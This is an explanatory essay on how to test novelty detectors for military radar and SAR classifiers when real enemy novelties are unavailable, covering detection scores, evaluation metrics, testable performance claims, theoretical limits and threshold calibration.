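# Testing novelty detectors for military sensors when the novelties that matter cannot be obtained

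## What a novelty detector does, and why its test examples are missing

A novelty detector is software that runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs that look unlike the data the classifier learned from. Armed forces want such detectors because their operators act on a classifier's identification of vehicles, ships and radars, sometimes within seconds. An enemy also has good reason to use something that nobody has catalogued. A classifier's normal data are data of the kind it learned from, which researchers call "in-distribution". A novelty is an input of a kind absent from the normal data, which researchers call "out-of-distribution", or OOD.

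Testing a novelty detector requires examples of novelties, but testers cannot obtain the ones that matter most, such as a radar mode that an enemy has never switched on in peacetime. They therefore use whatever examples are available as stand-ins. The value of the test depends on how well the detector's score on these stand-ins predicts its performance on the real novelties.

### Two sensors and their classifiers

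Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. Militaries value it because it works in darkness and through cloud, but the images are hard to read. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its surfaces reflect the signal back, the cluster changes with the viewing angle, and a grainy interference pattern called speckle covers the whole image. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns objects in such data to known target types. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993 and describes three stages. Pre-screening discards the parts of a large scene that clearly hold no target, discrimination separates likely targets from natural clutter in the remaining regions, and classification names the target type. A novelty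 detector usually works at the classification stage, so it never receives an object that pre-screening has discarded, and a test on already cropped vehicle images doesn't count such misses in the score.

Military aircraft carry a different sort of sensor, the radar warning receiver, which picks up pulses from any radar that illuminates the aircraft. Brad Frieden, an engineer at the test-equipment maker Keysight, explains in *Aerospace America* that the receiver has to identify the source and warn the pilot, while a jammer stands ready to respond automatically. The receiver identifies sources largely by looking them up. Rohde & Schwarz's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), a sponsored article by another equipment maker, describes the traditional method, in which the system measures a signal's centre frequency, bandwidth, modulation, frequency-hopping pattern and the interval between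 pulses, then matches those values against a stored threat library.

Keeping the library current is ongoing work. *JP 3-85*, the US Joint Staff's 2020 manual on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, describes how staff collect signals, compare them with those the equipment is set up to recognise, check that a change is real and not a malfunction or a collection error, and then alter tactics, software or hardware. Programmers also tailor libraries to a region, which usually reduces the number of threats in memory, speeds up processing and produces fewer ambiguous warnings. A radar that they leave out is then a novelty to that receiver, even if intelligence analysts know it well.

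### Why an unknown object gets a known name

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has no way to answer "something else". Take a recogniser that knows three vehicles: the T-72 tank, the T-62 tank and the BMP-2 infantry carrier. Its last layer produces a raw score a for each, and a step called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class c) = exp(a_c) / [exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + exp(a_3)]

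Raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 give the T-72 a probability of about 95 per cent. Suppose that a missile launcher of a new design produces raw scores of 2, −1 and −3. The evidence for every class is far weaker, but softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the launcher is also classified as a T-72 with a probability of about 95 per cent.

The fault comes from how developers usually train these systems. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, point out that standard deep-learning objectives make a closed-world assumption and give no guidance on unfamiliar data. The same fault occurs in radio fingerprinting, where software identifies individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware, a task related to the threat-library problem. According to *Physical Layer-Based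 Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a closed-set classifier assigns a rogue device to whichever legitimate device has the closest features, and so lets an attacker in.

A receiver that matches pulses against a library can return "no match", which makes it a crude novelty detector. How often it does so depends on its tolerances. Wide tolerances let it match an unfamiliar signal to a known entry, while narrow ones make it reject known radars when reception is poor. After a "no match", the aircraft has no prepared countermeasure, as Rohde & Schwarz observe.

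### Scoring unfamiliarity

A novelty detector gives each input a single score, which should be higher the less familiar the input is. Most designs use one of three approaches.

Classifier confidence takes the least computation. The score is one minus the highest class probability. This assumes that unknown inputs receive low probabilities, an assumption that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes as common. The launcher above breaks it. A variant, the energy score, uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level: E = −log Σ exp(a). The energy is about −6.1 for the tank and −2.1 for the launcher, and since higher energy means less familiar, the score now separates the two. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) cites experiments in which energy separated novelties better than confidence did. Energy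 still fails when a novelty happens to produce a high raw score for one class.

Distance scores use the classifier's features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. Training images of one vehicle type form a cloud in this feature space. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input z to a cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ is the square root of (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), so a deviation counts for less in directions where the cloud is wide. The score is the distance to the nearest cloud. The method assumes that the clouds are roughly Gaussian. It can also miss a new vehicle, because the network learned features that tell known vehicles apart, and the new one may differ only in ways that those features ignore.

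Reconstruction error needs a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Developers train it only on normal data, so it should rebuild familiar inputs well and strange ones badly. The score is the size of the mismatch between the input and the rebuilt version. Speckle makes this score less reliable, because random grain is hard to rebuild even in an ordinary image. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi count autoencoders among the early methods, which often required changes to training and a lot of computing. Scores that work on an already trained classifier have since become the dominant approach, and they suit armed forces that cannot retrain fielded systems.

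Whichever score the designers choose, the detector flags the input if the score is at least a threshold τ and otherwise leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

How well the decision works depends heavily on which novelty turns up. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a classifier on five of the ten vehicle types they took from MSTAR, a public set of military radar images, and tested it on all ten. When the known types were a self-propelled gun and four armoured personnel and scout vehicles, confidence separated known from unknown fairly well across 3,502 test images. When they trained on the other five types instead (two tanks, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun), the boundary became much less distinct, although the best threshold hardly moved. The first test alone would have made confidence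 scores look reliable. Lee and Kim also set each threshold at the value that best divided known from unknown in the test data, which nobody can do for a vehicle that has not appeared yet. A better score cannot remove the difficulty altogether, because theorists have proved that no detector catches every possible novelty.

### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of novelties that it flags at a stated false-alarm rate. The table uses invented figures for a detector that receives 10,000 normal inputs and 100 novelties.

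| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged (of 10,000) | False-alarm rate | Novelties flagged (of 100) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 20% |
| Middle | 100 | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| Loose | 1,000 | 10% | 95 | 95% |

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random novelty as more unfamiliar than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has a million possible pairs of one novelty and one normal input. If a pair counts as half when both scores fall in the same band of the table, the novelty scores as more unfamiliar in 946,000 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.946.

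Suppose a unit receives 10,000 normal inputs a day and its analysts can look into only ten false alarms in that time. They have to use the strict threshold, so they miss 80 of every 100 novelties. The AUROC is high despite these misses because most of its wins are easy. Of those wins, 877,500 are against the 9,000 most ordinary-looking normal inputs, which don't raise an alarm even at the loose threshold. A second detector that caught 60 of every 100 novelties with the same ten false alarms, and ranked everything else at random, would catch three times as many novelties for this unit, but its AUROC would be only 0.80.

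Many papers report "FPR95", the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, but they differ on which class they call positive. Some treat novelties as positive. They set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of novelties and report the share of normal inputs that it flags, which is 10 per cent in the table. Others treat normal inputs as positive. They set the threshold to pass 95 per cent of normal inputs and report the share of novelties that also pass, which for the same detector is 30 per cent if scores are spread evenly between the middle and loose thresholds. Lower is better under both conventions, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which one a paper used. An official comparing two suppliers' figures should ask which convention each supplier used.

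### Why the examples are missing

Measuring a detection rate requires examples of novelties, which armed forces try to hide from each other. The Joint Staff's glossary in *JP 3-85* defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, weapons and other systems that will help in war "if unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used". An opponent who knew them in advance could exploit or neutralise them, so a mode that the other side has already recorded is much less useful. An older manual, *JP 3-13.1*, adds that forces deliberately hold these modes back for war or emergency, and that opponents seldom, if ever, intercept them earlier. Both manuals are American, but a tester has to assume that an enemy also holds modes back.

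Small wars are also likely to provide few examples. NATO's procedures for exchanging information on reserve modes and deciding when to switch to them are for times of tension, and the Joint Staff thinks activation is unlikely in low-level conflict. Rohde & Schwarz says real-world collection is unlikely ever to capture such a signal. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells equipment for generating substitutes, but the doctrine is consistent with it.

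Other novelties do not exist yet. A detector may stay in service for many years, and a vehicle it has to detect in its eighth year may be only a drawing, or not yet designed, at the time of the acceptance test. Spying cannot provide sensor data on a vehicle that has not been built. A software-controlled radar may need only new code to gain a new mode, which can leave even less warning.

Conditions can also be novel when every object in them is familiar. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi distinguish semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where known classes look different, such as a car covered in snow in a photograph or a known transmitter using a frequency mode absent from the training data. They want the detector to flag both, because the classifier's answer is unreliable in either case. A real crisis would bring covariate shift on a large scale, with heavy jamming, decoys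 and crowded frequencies all at once. Exercises reproduce only some of this. Frieden notes that even a flight test of a single aircraft's equipment may radiate sensitive signals that others could intercept.

When intelligence does obtain a recording of a new threat, the reprogramming routine in *JP 3-85* is meant to get that threat into the equipment as fast as possible. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) formalises the same step for radio fingerprinting. Its system identifies registered devices, recognises when a transmission comes from an unseen one, and eventually adds that device to the registered set. After that update, the recording can test the classifier but not the detector, because it is no longer a novelty. Keeping it out of the library to preserve it for testing would leave crews exposed to a radar that their own side knows about. A tester can instead train a second copy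 of the classifier without that radar and try the recording on the copy. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does not test the fielded system itself.

Secrecy on the tester's own side further reduces the supply of test examples. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) attributes its reliance on synthetic data to security classification rules and US arms-export controls, which keep operational recordings of radar signals out of open research. Much of the published evidence on radar signals therefore comes from people who have never had access to such recordings, even of the ordinary enemy radars that make up the normal data.

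The shortage affects developers as well as testers. Most detectors have parameters that developers tune on sample novelties, but Mondal and Sundaramoorthi consider it impractical to collect representative samples of radio signals in advance. They tuned their detectors without any, and on POWDER, a public set of transmitter recordings, the results were comparable to those of detectors tuned on true novelties. That is encouraging for developers, but testing the detectors still required signals to serve as novelties.

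Testers and developers get such substitutes from four sources:

- Existing datasets supply classes that the tester withholds from training, or material from elsewhere. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) confronted a SAR classifier with greyscale photographs of everyday objects and with pure random noise, while a receiver team might draw on the roughly two million radar waveforms that White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, recorded over the air.
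- Outlier collections are large, mixed sets that developers assemble for training, so that the model learns to be unconfident about unfamiliar inputs; with one of these Inkawhich and colleagues nearly doubled detection performance in some settings.
- Simulation produces images or signals from a model of the threat, as in the Alan Turing Institute's synthetic radar dataset, whose test files hold up to 110 transmitters each, or in the bench equipment that plays an enemy radar into a real receiver.
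- Red teams, groups whose job is to act as the enemy, build anomalies by hand to get past the detector, within the limits of what they can imagine and afford.

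## Stating what the detector must catch, and what no test can show

A supplier who promises that a detector "catches unknown threats" has promised nothing that a tester can check, because nobody can list the unknown threats. A testable claim names the sensor, the normal conditions, the kind of novelty, the false-alarm rate and the required detection rate. For a vehicle recogniser it might read as follows:

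> This claim applies to radar images of single vehicles on open ground without snow, taken at a resolution of 0.3 metres with the radar looking down at 15 to 30 degrees. On these images, detector version 2 running with classifier version 7 flags at most 1 per cent of images of the twenty vehicle types in the training set. At the same threshold, it flags at least 80 per cent of images of tracked missile launchers of types absent from that set.

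A test can prove this claim wrong. The supplier has failed if the detector flags 3 per cent of the ordinary images, or only half of the launcher images. The words "at the same threshold" stop a supplier from quoting the false-alarm rate at a strict setting and the detection rate at a loose one. The claim includes version numbers because retraining a classifier changes the features and raw scores that most detectors use to compute unfamiliarity.

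The claim also specifies the unit being counted, which here is the image. Suppose an aircraft images each launcher ten times and the detector flags one launcher image in ten. If the flags are independent, the detector catches about 65 per cent of launchers at least once. If it flags every image of some launchers and no image of the others, it catches 10 per cent. An official who cares about launchers should ask for the detection rate per launcher.

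The 1 per cent depends on how many false alarms analysts can handle, and the number of launcher types in the test limits how far anyone can generalise the 80 per cent to other types. The claim does not cover the secret launcher itself, because a tester can measure detection only on launchers that exist and that the developer kept out of training. Applying the result to the secret launcher requires the additional assumption that it will resemble them. The supplier should write this assumption beside the claim, where an intelligence analyst can dispute it.

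### Four kinds of novelty

The phrase "kind of novelty" needs the most care, since the word covers at least four different situations.

The simplest kind of novelty is a new object, such as a vehicle or radar of a type absent from the normal data. Any known label the classifier gives it will be wrong.

A known object can also appear in a new state. A T-72 may carry extra armour or have its turret turned to the side, and a catalogued radar may switch to a wartime reserve mode. The classifier may still identify the object correctly, but for the radar this might lead the crew to use a countermeasure that no longer works.

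Third, a change in the sensor or the environment, such as snow, jamming or a replacement antenna, can alter every input at once. A detector that works as intended would then flag nearly everything, giving operators thousands of alarms with one cause. They need a single warning that conditions have changed, so a claim about detecting this kind of novelty should be about how soon the warning comes, not what share of images the detector flags.

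Finally, the novelty may lie in a pattern of events. Six known air-defence radars that normally take turns might all switch on in the same minute. Each signal is familiar, so a detector that scores one input at a time will pass all six. Catching the pattern requires a component that looks at stretches of time, and this component has far fewer examples to learn from, since a year of recordings may hold millions of pulses but only 365 days.

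Pooling different kinds of novelty produces misleading scores. If a test set contains 90 images of known vehicles in snow and 10 of new vehicles, a detector that flags all the snow images and none of the new vehicles has a detection rate of 90 per cent. A claim about a detector should therefore include a separate rate for each kind of novelty it covers and list the kinds it doesn't cover.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

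Radar engineers met part of this problem decades ago. How a vehicle appears in a SAR image depends on the target, the environment and the sensor, and engineers came to group the sources of variation under those three headings. The sensor group alone includes the radar's downward angle, its sideways angle from the flight path, polarisation, frequency and bandwidth. Lincoln Laboratory, in a report for the US defence department on modelling the performance of recognition software, concluded that there is no single "ATR problem". A recognition rate therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

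The solution was to name two kinds of test conditions, standard and extended. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely match the training images. In the usual experiment on the MSTAR vehicle set, developers train on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on the same vehicle types at 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions differ from the training data in ways the tester states beforehand, such as a steeper angle, a turned turret, different equipment on the hull or a partly hidden vehicle.

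Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explained why such departures mattered for the choice of method. A recogniser that predicts a target's appearance from a model can adjust its predictions to a new scenario, but one that matches against measured examples can handle only the scenarios in its database. Classifiers that learn from recorded images share much of this weakness, which is one reason they need a novelty detector.

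The writer of a claim can use the old lists as a checklist. For each extended condition, the writer has to decide whether it is normal, in which case the detector should not flag it, or novel, in which case it should. Without that decision, when the detector flags a T-72 with its turret turned, one tester can record a false alarm and another a detection.

The lists have two weaknesses. First, their labels never acquired fixed definitions. By 2021 the MSTAR literature contained more than 17 versions of the standard trial and more than 33 of the extended one, so a report that a detector was "tested under extended conditions" needs to specify those conditions. The second weakness is more serious: experimenters knew both the training and test targets in advance. Extended conditions vary known vehicles in ways that engineers have already thought of. Such tests are good at revealing how a detector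 treats the second and third kinds of novelty, but they reveal little about the first.

### Novelty, or the errors it causes?

An operator worries about novelty mainly because the classifier will misclassify it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that evaluators should measure the errors directly. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. The ideal monitor flags every input outside that scope and no others, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

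This target is well defined. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. Anyone with the labels can tell which photographs the classifier got wrong, but it is hard to say at which step the photographs became novel.

They also asked how much safety a perfect novelty detector would bring. Because they knew which test images were novel, they could simulate a detector that flagged all of them and nothing else. In 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the classifier's errors. The rest were mistakes on ordinary images, which a perfect novelty detector passes by definition. The simulated detector missed even more errors when the novelty was a change in image quality or an adversarial attack, a small alteration made to fool the classifier.

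The 93 per cent would be far lower where novelties are rare. If a classifier is right on 95 per cent of normal inputs, then on a day with 10,000 normal inputs and 100 novelties it makes 500 errors on the normal inputs and 100 on the novelties. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100 errors on novelties, about 17 per cent of the total. An official who takes "detects all novelties" to mean "catches the classifier's mistakes" would not expect the other 500 errors.

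Later work has taken up the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for such monitors, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-assisted aircraft landing, describes the scope more loosely as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. The looser version suits target recognition, where mistaking a T-62 for a T-72 may be tolerable but mistaking an ambulance for either is not.

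For military sensors, though, the classifier's errors are an incomplete target for the detector. Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring errors partly because it is easy with labelled data and the classifier's predictions. No labelled data exist for a secret system, so targeting errors does not supply the missing examples. For a new object, targeting errors is almost the same as targeting novelty, because every answer on the classifier's fixed list is wrong. Armed forces also need to know about some novelties that cause no error. A T-72 with an unfamiliar kind of armour is worth reporting even if the classifier names it correctly. Finally, a scope belongs to one trained network, so the measurement no longer applies once the developer retrains it.

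It makes sense to ask for two separate figures, the detection rate for each kind of novelty and the share of the classifier's errors on normal data that the detector flags. Those flags count towards the false-alarm rate because the inputs are normal, but an operator may still find them useful.

### A worked example with two novelties

Even a well-written claim depends on an assumption about the novelty. Suppose a detector reduces each input to a single number x. On normal data, x follows N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester knows this distribution exactly, as if from an unlimited supply of normal recordings. The novelty score is the absolute value of x, and the detector flags any input that scores above 1.96, so it flags 5 per cent of normal inputs.

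The first novelty follows N(4,1). The detector misses it only when x falls between −1.96 and 1.96. The upper limit is 2.04 standard deviations below the novelty's mean, and the chance of a value below the lower limit is negligible, so the detector misses about 2 per cent of cases and detects about 98 per cent. The AUROC is above 0.99.

The second novelty also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is only 0.25. A decoy that returns the average echo of a tank, with less variation than real tanks show, might behave like this. The threshold now lies 7.84 standard deviations from the mean, and the detector will practically never flag the decoy. To find the AUROC, write the decoy's reading as 0.25 times a standard normal variable Z₁ and the normal reading as another, Z₂. The decoy scores as more unfamiliar when |Z₂/Z₁| is below 0.25. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables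 follows a known curve, the Cauchy distribution, which gives

AUROC = (2/π) × arctan(0.25) ≈ 0.16

A value so far below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks the decoy as more ordinary than the real thing.

The designer could have chosen differently. The table compares three rules, each of which flags 5 per cent of normal inputs.

| Rule | Detection rate for N(4,1) | Detection rate for the decoy |
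|---|---|---|
| Flag absolute values above 1.96 | 98% | about 0% |
| Flag absolute values below 0.063 | about 0% | 20% |
| Flag absolute values above 2.24 or below 0.031 | 96% | 10% |

The three rules have the same false-alarm rate on normal data, and more normal data would not help the tester choose between them, since the tester already knows the normal distribution perfectly. Only a belief about which novelty will turn up can justify choosing one. The third rule looks like worthwhile protection, since it does only two percentage points worse on the first novelty, but before choosing it a designer would have to suspect that readings could be too ordinary.

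The 20 per cent is also the most that any rule could catch from single readings at the same false-alarm rate, even if the tester had a complete recording of the decoy. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule for a known novelty flags the inputs where the novelty is most probable relative to normal data. For the decoy those are the values nearest zero, which the second rule already flags. Five independent readings of the same object would allow much better detection, because the sum of their squares falls below 1.145 for 5 per cent of normal sets and for more than 99 per cent of decoy sets. However, successive looks at one vehicle are seldom independent, and someone would still have to think of testing for too little variation.

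### What theorists have proved

The example illustrates a general point, that what counts as an anomaly depends on choices that the normal data do not determine. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) builds these choices into its definition of an anomaly. The analyst chooses a reference distribution μ and a level ρ. An input x is anomalous if h(x) is at or below ρ, where h(x) is the density of the normal data relative to μ, or how much more common x is among normal data than under the reference.

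In the worked example, if μ spreads its probability evenly over a wide range, h is lowest far from zero, and the definition yields the first rule. If μ is the decoy's distribution, h(x) = 0.25 × exp(7.5x²), which is lowest at zero, and the definition yields the second rule. The normal data are identical in both cases. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly assume an even reference, so a buyer of such a detector has accepted an assumption about the enemy that may not be in the contract.

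Once the reference is explicit, testing becomes possible. A tester draws artificial samples from μ and computes

error = [share of normal inputs rejected + ρ × share of reference samples accepted] / (1 + ρ)

Steinwart and colleagues proved that a sequence of detectors approaches the correct boundary if and only if this error approaches its minimum. They doubted that any method could measure the distance to the correct boundary with guaranteed accuracy using only normal test data. In a practical test, a collection of stand-ins represents μ. The resulting score is valid for that collection, but the theorem does not justify applying it to another.

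Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a stronger negative result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For any score, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the normal distribution, there are novelties that the detector flags exactly as often as it flags normal inputs. Their main assumption is that the score discards some information, so different inputs can share a score. Any detector that reduces an image of thousands of pixels to one number meets this assumption.

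The proof constructs the undetectable novelty by rearranging the inputs that share each score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. If the score is |x| and the novel readings have the usual sizes but are all positive, the detector flags them 5 per cent of the time, as often as it flags normal data. Zhang and colleagues give a two-dimensional case in which normal points form a round Gaussian cloud and the score depends on distance from the centre. They move every point onto a single diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A person would see the change at once, but the scores have the same distribution as before.

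This theorem shows that such novelties exist, but not that an enemy will field one. An enemy who knew nothing about the detector would have to find one by accident, while an enemy with a copy of the detector could search for one. The theorem also concerns detectors that judge one input at a time.

Real detectors have blind spots of the same sort. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three toy datasets. In the first, normal points lie along a line, and in the second around a distorted circle. The third has ten dimensions, one of which never varies. The Mahalanobis distance worked very well on the line but failed on the circle, because it describes normal data as a single cloud. The centre of that cloud is the empty middle of the circle, so a novel point there looks normal. The Local Outlier Factor, a density method, handled both the line and the circle but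 failed on the third dataset. A tester who had tried only the line would have approved both detectors.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that if a novelty can produce inputs that normal objects also produce, no method can separate the two without error. The decoy's 20 per cent ceiling is a severe case. They further showed that a more accurate model of the normal data need not make a better detector. With a million equally probable normal inputs and 10,000 novel ones, a model that wrongly moves 1 per cent of its probability onto the novel inputs gives each of them a higher probability than any normal input. A detector that relies on these probabilities would therefore rank every novel input as more normal than the normal ones. Yet the model's average log-probability on normal data, the usual measure of fit, falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. A supplier's evidence that its software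 models ordinary radar returns very well is therefore weak evidence that it will detect novelties.

Collecting more normal data does not guarantee a way round these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this problem using learning theory in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable for a stated range of situations if some training method that uses only normal data gets ever closer to the best available detector as the data grow, in every situation in the range. If the range includes every possible combination of normal data and novelty, detection is not learnable for any detector worth considering. The obstacle is again overlap, because the best rule for normal data alone is to flag nothing and the best rule for novelties alone is to flag everything, so no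 single rule can be best for both where they overlap.

Fang and colleagues proved that, when overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 128 by 128 pixel images with 256 grey levels has more than 39,000 digits. Because the guarantee takes effect only as the data grow without limit, it gives little assurance with so many possible inputs.

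Their more useful theorem covers a limited set of normal distributions, as when a developer has a few datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds: for each normal distribution, the detector's design must allow one rule that is nearly the best both on the normal data and on every novelty that might accompany it. Such a rule exists if normal readings always lie between −3 and 3 and novelties always lie outside that range, but not if the decoy is among the possible novelties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work universally, but that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from normal ones in content and style.

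*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of data suffices for all the cases in the range, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the earlier negative results become positive if only non-uniform learnability is required. This helps research on methods but is less useful at an acceptance test, because a tester who doesn't know which case applies cannot tell whether the developer collected enough data.

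### Do classifier scores answer the wrong question?

The theorems do not rule out detectors that work on the novelties likely to occur. A newer criticism concerns the scores most detectors use, which come from a classifier trained only to tell known classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this whole approach is misconceived, because neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and a distance score measures whether the features are unusual.

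Their simplest experiment used a classifier that could tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95 per cent accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs landed among the cats in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance.

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty, because classifiers can be unsure about normal data and confident about novelties. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, are normal data but show several objects, so classifiers are rightly unsure about them. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from a set of true novelties with an AUROC of only about 0.6. These scores also miss novelties that classifiers label confidently. When Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers, with each threshold set to flag 5 per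 cent of normal images, the scores missed more than 60 per cent of the novelties on average.

To find out how much of the failure was unavoidable, they trained a simple linear separator on the features of both normal and novel images. They called it an oracle because no real developer could train one for an unknown threat. Where even the oracle confused the two groups, the classifier had discarded the information needed to tell them apart. On a difficult set of novelties, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect even with features from a very large model trained on images from across the internet. Features that carried no useful signal also added noise to the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best selection for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

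Li and colleagues would rather estimate the probability that an input is novel. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio of the input's probability under the novelty to its probability under the normal data. The denominator can be estimated from recordings, but the numerator requires the distribution of the secret system, the same missing distribution that Steinwart and colleagues had the analyst supply as μ. Li and colleagues are therefore right about what to estimate, but they don't give a tester a way to estimate it.

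Defenders of the existing scores can reasonably argue that an indirect measure can be useful if it rises when the thing of interest is present, and that experiments on a stated class of novelties can test whether it does. Li and colleagues themselves grant that training on many classes generally improves detection, and even on the hard set the large model's features held most of the information needed. The theorems of Fang and colleagues also support this defence, since their positive results depend on limiting what the novelty can be. Physical limits also restrict the possible novelties. A launcher has to carry its missile, and a radar has to put enough energy on a distant aircraft to get an echo, so an enemy cannot choose freely from every mathematically possible distribution. I think the critics are right about detectors sold as general alarms, and the defenders are right about narrower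 claims like the one on tracked launchers.

A tester can use the oracle to examine such a claim. The tester fits a linear separator between the features of launchers that the developer withheld from training and those of normal vehicles, then tries it on launcher types not used in the fit. If it does badly even on the types used to fit it, a better threshold or distance formula is unlikely to fix the detector, and the developer probably needs a classifier that learns richer features. The linear separator gives only a rough upper limit on performance, since a curved boundary might do better. If it does well on the types used to fit it but badly on the others, the features hold the information, but the direction that separates one launcher type from normal vehicles does not work for other types.

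## Setting the threshold on normal data, in peacetime and in crisis

The launcher claim includes both a false-alarm rate and a detection rate. The false-alarm rate is easier to test because the test needs only normal data, which an armed force can record in quantity. A tester chooses the threshold at which the detector flags the permitted share of normal inputs, then checks that share on fresh normal inputs. The measured rate applies in the field only while the background resembles the recordings, and in a crisis the background may differ.

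### How radars keep their false-alarm rate constant

Radar engineers have long set thresholds this way. A radar searching for targets divides its view into cells and decides for each cell whether the echo stands out from the background. In the simplest noise model, the chance that background power exceeds λ times its mean is e^(−λ), so a threshold of 6.9 times the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If jamming doubles the mean and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.2 per cent.

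Constant-false-alarm-rate processing, or CFAR, therefore moves the threshold with the background. The radar averages the power in the cells around the one under test, leaving out the closest ones in case the target spills into them, and multiplies the average by a fixed factor to set the threshold. With 16 surrounding cells, the factor has to be about 8.6 to allow for error in the average, instead of the 6.9 that would be enough without that error.

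The method works if the surrounding cells resemble the one under test. Zhou and colleagues describe how a large window can cover two kinds of terrain and bias the estimate. They find that a variant that uses a ranked value instead of the average works better near the boundary. The false-alarm rate an engineer sets can also differ from the rate that results, and *CT-CFAR* (2025) defines the two separately, so an acceptance report should give the measured rate.

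### Conformal p-values

The scores of a neural network follow no textbook curve, so a tester cannot calculate a factor like 6.9 for them. Conformal methods take the threshold directly from a sample of normal scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied how to do this for outlier detection. The tester sets aside n normal inputs, called the calibration set, and computes their scores. Each new input x then gets a p-value:

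p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x when p(x) is at or below the permitted false-alarm rate α. The chance that it flags a new normal input is then at most α, regardless of the detector or the distribution of its scores.

The condition is that the calibration inputs and the new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. With nine calibration scores, a new normal score then has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest, and the formula gives it a p-value of 0.1 when it is. Images from the developer's training set do not qualify as calibration data because an autoencoder rebuilds the images it trained on unusually well. Their scores are therefore too low, and a threshold based on them would produce too many false alarms.

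The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it, but would flag novelties no more often than normal inputs.

Low false-alarm rates require large calibration sets. The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 of them. With 500 inputs, the smallest value is about 0.002, so a detector with a threshold of 0.001 would never flag any input, however strange.

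Even 999 is a bare minimum, because the threshold is then the highest calibration score. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a tester with one set may be unlucky, and they give the distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a single set. With 999 inputs and α at 0.001, the chance that the true rate exceeds a value r is (1 − r)^999. The true rate therefore has a 37 per cent chance of exceeding 0.1 per cent and a 14 per cent chance of exceeding 0.2 per cent.

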